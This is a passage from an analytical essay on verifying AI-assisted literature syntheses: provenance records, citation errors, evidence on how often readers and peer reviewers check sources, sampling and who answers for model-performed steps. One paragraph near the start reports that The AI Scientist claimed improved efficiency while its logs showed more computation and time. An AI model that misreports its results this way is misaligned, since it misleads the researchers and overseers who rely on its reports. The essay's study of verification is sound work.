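People already rely on AI-assisted syntheses, and given the measured rates of miscitation, some of their claims are almost certainly unsupported. To judge whether a synthesis deserves trust, a reader needs to know the evidence behind it. A doctor who only wants to check whether Drug D works could read a good meta-analysis instead, without knowing what the agent read.

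The claim about effort is the weakest. Rasheed and colleagues rely on the case of The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system that tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method used 23% more computation and 18% more time, yet its paper reported improved efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours in the code and logs working out what had gone wrong. In the XCIENTIST audit, by contrast, a strong model with web access settled 170 of the 198 previously unverifiable links. Finding the evidence for a literature synthesis should often be easier still, because the sources are mostly published and readers can start from the citation.

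Details such as which passage the system read, which papers it rejected and why are much harder to recover once the synthesis is finished, which is the strongest reason to keep a record during writing. Whether the record makes checking much easier depends on how people use it, and the proposals described here include no measurements of this. There is therefore good reason to record the passages behind important claims and the papers left out, but not yet to build a full graph for every sentence.

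### Will better models make the record unnecessary?

This objection holds for fabricated references. In 2023, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, but Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent any. A developer who had built an elaborate record in 2023 just to prove that each reference existed would have solved a problem that has since largely gone away for users of the best models.

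The ScientistOne audit suggests that a good model isn't enough to prevent invented references. Among systems running on the same model, the share of invented references ranged from zero to 21%. The two systems with the highest shares, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, wrote references from the model's memory, while the two with none took them from database searches. Looking up each reference also shows developers which ones are invented, which makes fabrication easier to reduce than miscitation.

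Larger models may even make claims harder to trace to their evidence. Abbas and colleagues found that within the Qwen family, larger models drew a greater share of their claims from memory, presumably because a model that has learned more relies less on its documents. The trend may not continue beyond 14 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. Even with a better model, a journal may later retract a trial used in the synthesis, and anyone who wants to find every sentence that depends on that trial will then need the links.

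### Are ordinary logs enough?

Agent logs record every search, page and draft, but Rasheed and colleagues argue that they don't show why the agent drew a conclusion. Yin and colleagues add that when a log is organised by model calls, it takes further work to find out, for example, which claims in the final draft have no evidence.

Both points are fair, but in the AI Scientist case the logs were enough to refute a claim. The recorded computation and time contradicted the paper's claim that its method was efficient, so the evaluators didn't need to know why the system had made that claim. A link from the claim to those numbers would have saved them hours but wouldn't have changed their conclusion. As models get better at reading long logs, people may be able to build the links afterwards for the few claims in dispute, but only if the log contains the passages themselves.

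### Does a graph cost too much?

Rasheed and colleagues cite research in which agents that organised their tasks as graphs were cheaper and more successful than agents that kept no memory between steps. That research did not test whether graphs help people trace claims. Rasheed and colleagues also estimate that automatic checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. This is plausible for following a link, but deciding whether a passage supports a sentence usually requires another model call, which takes longer and costs more.

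ScientistOne matched or beat the human experts' solutions on all five of its main tasks while keeping its evidence. Meng and colleagues thus show that a system can keep such records without producing worse solutions, although this result doesn't show what resources a review team would need for the extra checking.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a system store an identifier and a hash for most items, which takes almost no resources, and a detailed record of the evidence only for selected claims. In the Drug D synthesis, the risk ratio of 0.85 and the sentence interpreting it would get the detailed record. An ordinary reference would be enough for a remark that many hospitals now use the drug.

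## What it takes for a reviewer to check the path

A detailed record of the evidence behind the Drug D sentence is useful only if somebody opens it. Studies of AI answers to everyday questions suggest that few readers follow even one link.

### How often readers open a citation

Google puts AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries with cited sources, above the results of some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports on the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages with a summary, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers collected the summaries a few weeks after the visits and recorded at most three sources for each, so they probably missed some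 clicks. But even if the true figure were several times higher, nearly all visits would still end without a click on a source.

People check somewhat more often when they know they are in an experiment. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. They used the mouse to check a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, which is closer to a reviewer's task. They looked most at ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

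None of these people were writing or reviewing a scientific synthesis. Researchers whose names will be on the paper have more reason to look, but there seems to be little data on how often they do.

### Trust without checking

Citations make readers trust an answer more, even when the citations are bad. In a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links raised trust in AI search answers, and that broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. In the chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues, random citations also raised trust compared with none, though less than relevant ones did. The results may differ because the random links came from other people's questions, so readers could see that a link was off topic by hovering over it, whereas they would have to click on a broken link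 to find the problem.

One citation raised trust about as much as five did. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

General users' votes on competing answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Researchers seem less easily swayed. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to scientific questions, reports a clear preference for correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, based on votes from 102 researchers. An answer with more citations than its rival was slightly less likely to win, and one that drew on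 a wider spread of sources was slightly more likely to. These votes are encouraging, but they don't show how many of the researchers opened the sources.

### Do peer reviewers check references?

The small amount of evidence available suggests that most reviewers don't check references thoroughly. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers for *GHOSTCITE*, and of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake reference. The survey recruited people through social media and emails to authors and committee members, so the respondents may not be typical.

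*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers in which GPTZero found fabricated references had each passed review by three to five experts. Sakai and colleagues blame time limits and heavy workloads for similar lapses at language-processing conferences.

Reviewers may also not notice when a real reference doesn't support the text. Retraction Watch's *‘An isolated incident’* (2020) describes a paper on medical students' attitudes to their training. The journal retracted the paper because the reviewers and editors had not confirmed that the references supported the author's claims about them, and because the author could not supply the data.

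### What checking costs, and what aids change

*RefVerifier* (2026) presents a tool for checking citations. The manuscripts in its live runs had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims, which gives an idea of how much a reviewer would have to check. No study discussed here times people checking claims in a scientific synthesis against their sources, so the nearest figures for time come from related work.

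*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that extracting data from trial reports with a model plus human review took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. At that rate, 39 references would take about nine hours. Checking one claim should be quicker than extracting a full set of data, but a volunteer reviewer is unlikely to spend even half of those nine hours.

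Having a person verify data extracted by a model can save time without reducing accuracy, but errors remain. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with human-only extraction inside six ongoing systematic reviews. With a person verifying the model's work, 9.0% of the items were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. The share of major errors was about the same (2.5% and 2.7%), and verification saved a median of 41 minutes per study. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a trial with 100 postgraduate students, also found that a second pass doesn't remove enough errors.

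Aids that point the checker to the right place have had mixed results:

- **Side-by-side display.** *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* describes a tool that shows a paper next to the extraction form and lets the user pin the passage behind each number. In the resulting trial, with 26 pairs of people, 17% of items contained errors when a second person verified them with the tool, and 16% when the second person worked without it.
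- **Highlighted text.** In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Highlighting the key facts cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students recognised more of the correct answers (84% against 79%), but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% without highlights.
- **Links from claims to evidence.** Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, gave 26 NASA researchers and engineers two AI-written drafts to edit, one with ordinary citations and one with a display of unsupported claims and omitted findings. The display lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. It did not significantly change how much of the draft they rewrote, and they found it harder to use.

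The result for highlights is the most worrying, because a checker's job is to find the wrong claims. Highlights probably make an answer look already verified. The study used short puzzles with a two-minute limit, so the effect may be smaller for a specialist reading a trial report. The PaperTrail result has a different weakness, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words people changed, and correcting a false risk ratio changes only one.

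A quotation from the source might help more. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sets out a test in which every clinical claim needs a verbatim quotation that supports it without further context. Software can confirm that the words are in the source, so the reader only has to judge whether they support the claim. However, a quotation can be accurate and appear to support the claim even if the rest of the paper qualifies it.

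### What a sample can tell

A reviewer who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If 5% of the claims in a long synthesis are wrong, a sample of 30 contains no error with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With 60 claims, the probability falls to about 5%.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance that 30 claims show no error | Chance that 60 claims show no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 55% |
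| 5% | 21% | 5% |
| 8% (major quotation errors in medical articles) | 8% | Under 1% |
| 17% (all quotation errors in medical articles) | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

Checking a sample of 30 claims is therefore a good way to expose a careless synthesis, but it provides only weak evidence that a synthesis is careful. Even if all 30 claims are sound, the checker can rule out only error rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence.

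These figures assume that the checker catches every error in the sample. If the checker caught only 72% of errors, as students did in the HoT experiment, a sample of 30 from a synthesis with 5% errors would look clean about 33% of the time. At the 55% that students caught when they had highlights, it would look clean about 43% of the time.

Random sampling can also miss important claims. If a synthesis has 200 claims, a random sample of 30 has only a 15% chance of including the sentence about Drug D and mortality. An error in that sentence could change how doctors treat patients, while an error in a remark about how many hospitals use the drug would not.

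The claims that matter most tend to have the longest paths. Suppose the path from the Drug D sentence to the patients has five links, and each holds 95% of the time. If the links fail independently, the whole path holds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a recommendation that needs three such paths has a sound basis only about 46% of the time. For one path to hold 95% of the time, each link would have to hold 99% of the time. In practice, faults probably cluster in badly made papers, so more paths would hold than if links failed independently.

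A person should check every link behind the claims that the conclusion depends on, including every number used in a calculation. For background claims, a sample is enough, because the aim is to estimate how careful the writer was. If the sample contains an error, the person should check all claims of the same kind, because one error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

### Dividing the work

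Authors have the best access to their sources and notes, and journals can require them to check everything. *Giving Credit* (2017) reports that reference errors in the *Canadian Journal of Anaesthesia* fell from 48% to 22% between 1990 and 1994. The likely cause was a rule that authors submit the first page of each work they cited. Authors who have to fetch the first page will at least find out whether the paper exists. But the rule can't show that they read the rest, and authors who have misunderstood a paper will probably misunderstand it again when they check.

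A second AI can check far more claims than a person can. RefVerifier processed a typical manuscript in 11 minutes. It found 91% of the passages a human annotator considered relevant, but the annotator considered only 53% of the passages it offered relevant. It also rated 25 of 118 claims as only partially supported where the annotator found full support, so a person would have to reread about a fifth of the claims unnecessarily.

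A person needs to review the flags, because most are false when faults are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) concludes that checking references with language models is worthwhile mainly where faults are common, as in a self-check before publication, or where a person later filters out the false alarms. These checks cost cents per reference, about a hundred times as much as simple rule-based software, and letting the model search in several steps multiplies the cost without a matching gain.

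The choice of checker matters too. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. With web search, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing. Most of these models date from 2025, and purpose-built checkers do far better, but an author who only asks a chatbot whether the references are real may learn very little.

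Errors that the writing model and the checking model share are more dangerous than false alarms, because a person who reviews only the flagged claims will not see them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are faulty. If the checking model catches 90% of the faults, five will remain. If it misreads 20 of those sources in the same way as the writing model and catches 90% of the other 30, 23 will remain.

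A writer and a checker can share errors even if they are different models. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for the AugMix paper in 16 papers at three conferences, and traced the mistake to a probable source, OpenReview's button for generating references. A checker that compared the reference with the same record would approve it. Using a checker from a different developer should remove some shared errors, but the two models may have learned from much the same text. Giving the checker the original paper and withholding the writer's notes probably helps more, since Rasheed and colleagues attribute many missed errors to reviewer agents that see only the writer's evidence.

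By sampling claims, independent auditors can measure the errors that the other two methods miss, and they should sample from the claims that the AI passed. In the earlier example of a support checker, the AI passed 580 of 1,000 citations, and about 20 of those 580 were faulty. An auditor who read 60 of the 580 carefully would find at least one fault almost nine times out of ten. Finding one wouldn't fix the others, but it would show that the AI had passed faulty citations. For a synthesis that will guide treatment, it is probably best for the author to check the decisive claims in full, an AI to screen the rest, and an auditor to sample what the AI passed.

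### Sources that a checker can't open or judge

Some links are impossible to check without access to the source. The clearest measurement comes from law, where Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted faults in excerpts from US court briefs and had an agent built on GPT-5 look for them. It caught every invented case and 84.0% of the cases that a brief misrepresented, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. The researchers attribute the gap to free databases, which often omit the official page numbers, so a better model would have the same problem.

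Scientific paywalls have a similar effect, because a checker without a subscription may see only the abstract. Automated checkers may also be barred from sources that people can read for free. CanLII, Canada's free database of court opinions, doesn't allow automated agents, and some scientific publishers also block them.

A precise pointer can also fail, because different PDF versions of one report may put the same table on different pages (Jap, Saldanha and colleagues, 2018, *Response to ‘Increasing value and reducing waste in data extraction’*). A note that the 0.85 is on page 7 is reliable only if it comes with the file or at least identifies the version.

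Supplementary files add another step. The deaths in each group of a Drug D trial may appear only in a spreadsheet on the journal's website, while the article gives the risk ratio. A reviewer who reads only the article can confirm that the meta-analysts copied the ratio correctly, but not that the trial team calculated it correctly.

Everyone has access to other passages, but only a specialist can judge them. A layperson can find "90-day mortality" in a trial report, but it takes someone who knows intensive care to notice that the team counted patients transferred to another hospital as alive, and to judge whether this matters. Experts disagree too. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, the two extraction methods were each about 90% accurate but agreed on only 77% of items, and deciding what counted as an error took subjective judgement. Reviewers who lack the expertise should say so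 in the record, because otherwise their tick looks the same as a specialist's.

### Who answers for a step that a model performed

In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court required the analysts who had tested the powder to testify in person. A model can't testify, so journal bodies hold people responsible for its work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects every author to accept accountability for the whole work, and it doesn't allow AI tools as authors because software can't take on that responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics also rejects AI tools as authors and holds human authors responsible for any part of a manuscript that an AI tool produced.

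| Steps in the Drug D path | Who or what acted | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording deaths and reporting the trials | Hospital staff and trial teams | The trials' authors |
| Choosing and pooling the trials | Meta-analysts | The meta-analysis's authors |
| Searching, reading, condensing, writing and citing | AI system | The synthesis's authors |
| Marking a retracted trial | Journal | The journal's editors and publisher |

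The third row is awkward because the authors answer for steps they did not see. An analyst in court can explain how they tested the powder, but authors who used AI for a synthesis can usually explain only which outputs they checked. This is a good reason to log who checked each decisive claim and which version of the source they read. An author who can't name anyone who checked the mortality figure has accepted responsibility for it without grounds to vouch for it.

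Denny and colleagues call reference integrity a shared responsibility of authors, reviewers, programme chairs, editors and publishers. This is fair, since each of them can stop a bad reference, but sharing responsibility can also let each assume that someone else has checked. The survey of reviewers suggests many of them make this assumption. Journals could reduce the problem by telling reviewers which claims the authors have verified and which they want a specialist to read.

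None of these rules apply when a doctor asks a deep research agent about Drug D. The answer has no author, reviewer or editor, and the company that runs the agent typically warns users to check its output. The doctor is the only person who can check the path, and has perhaps a few minutes between patients to do it.
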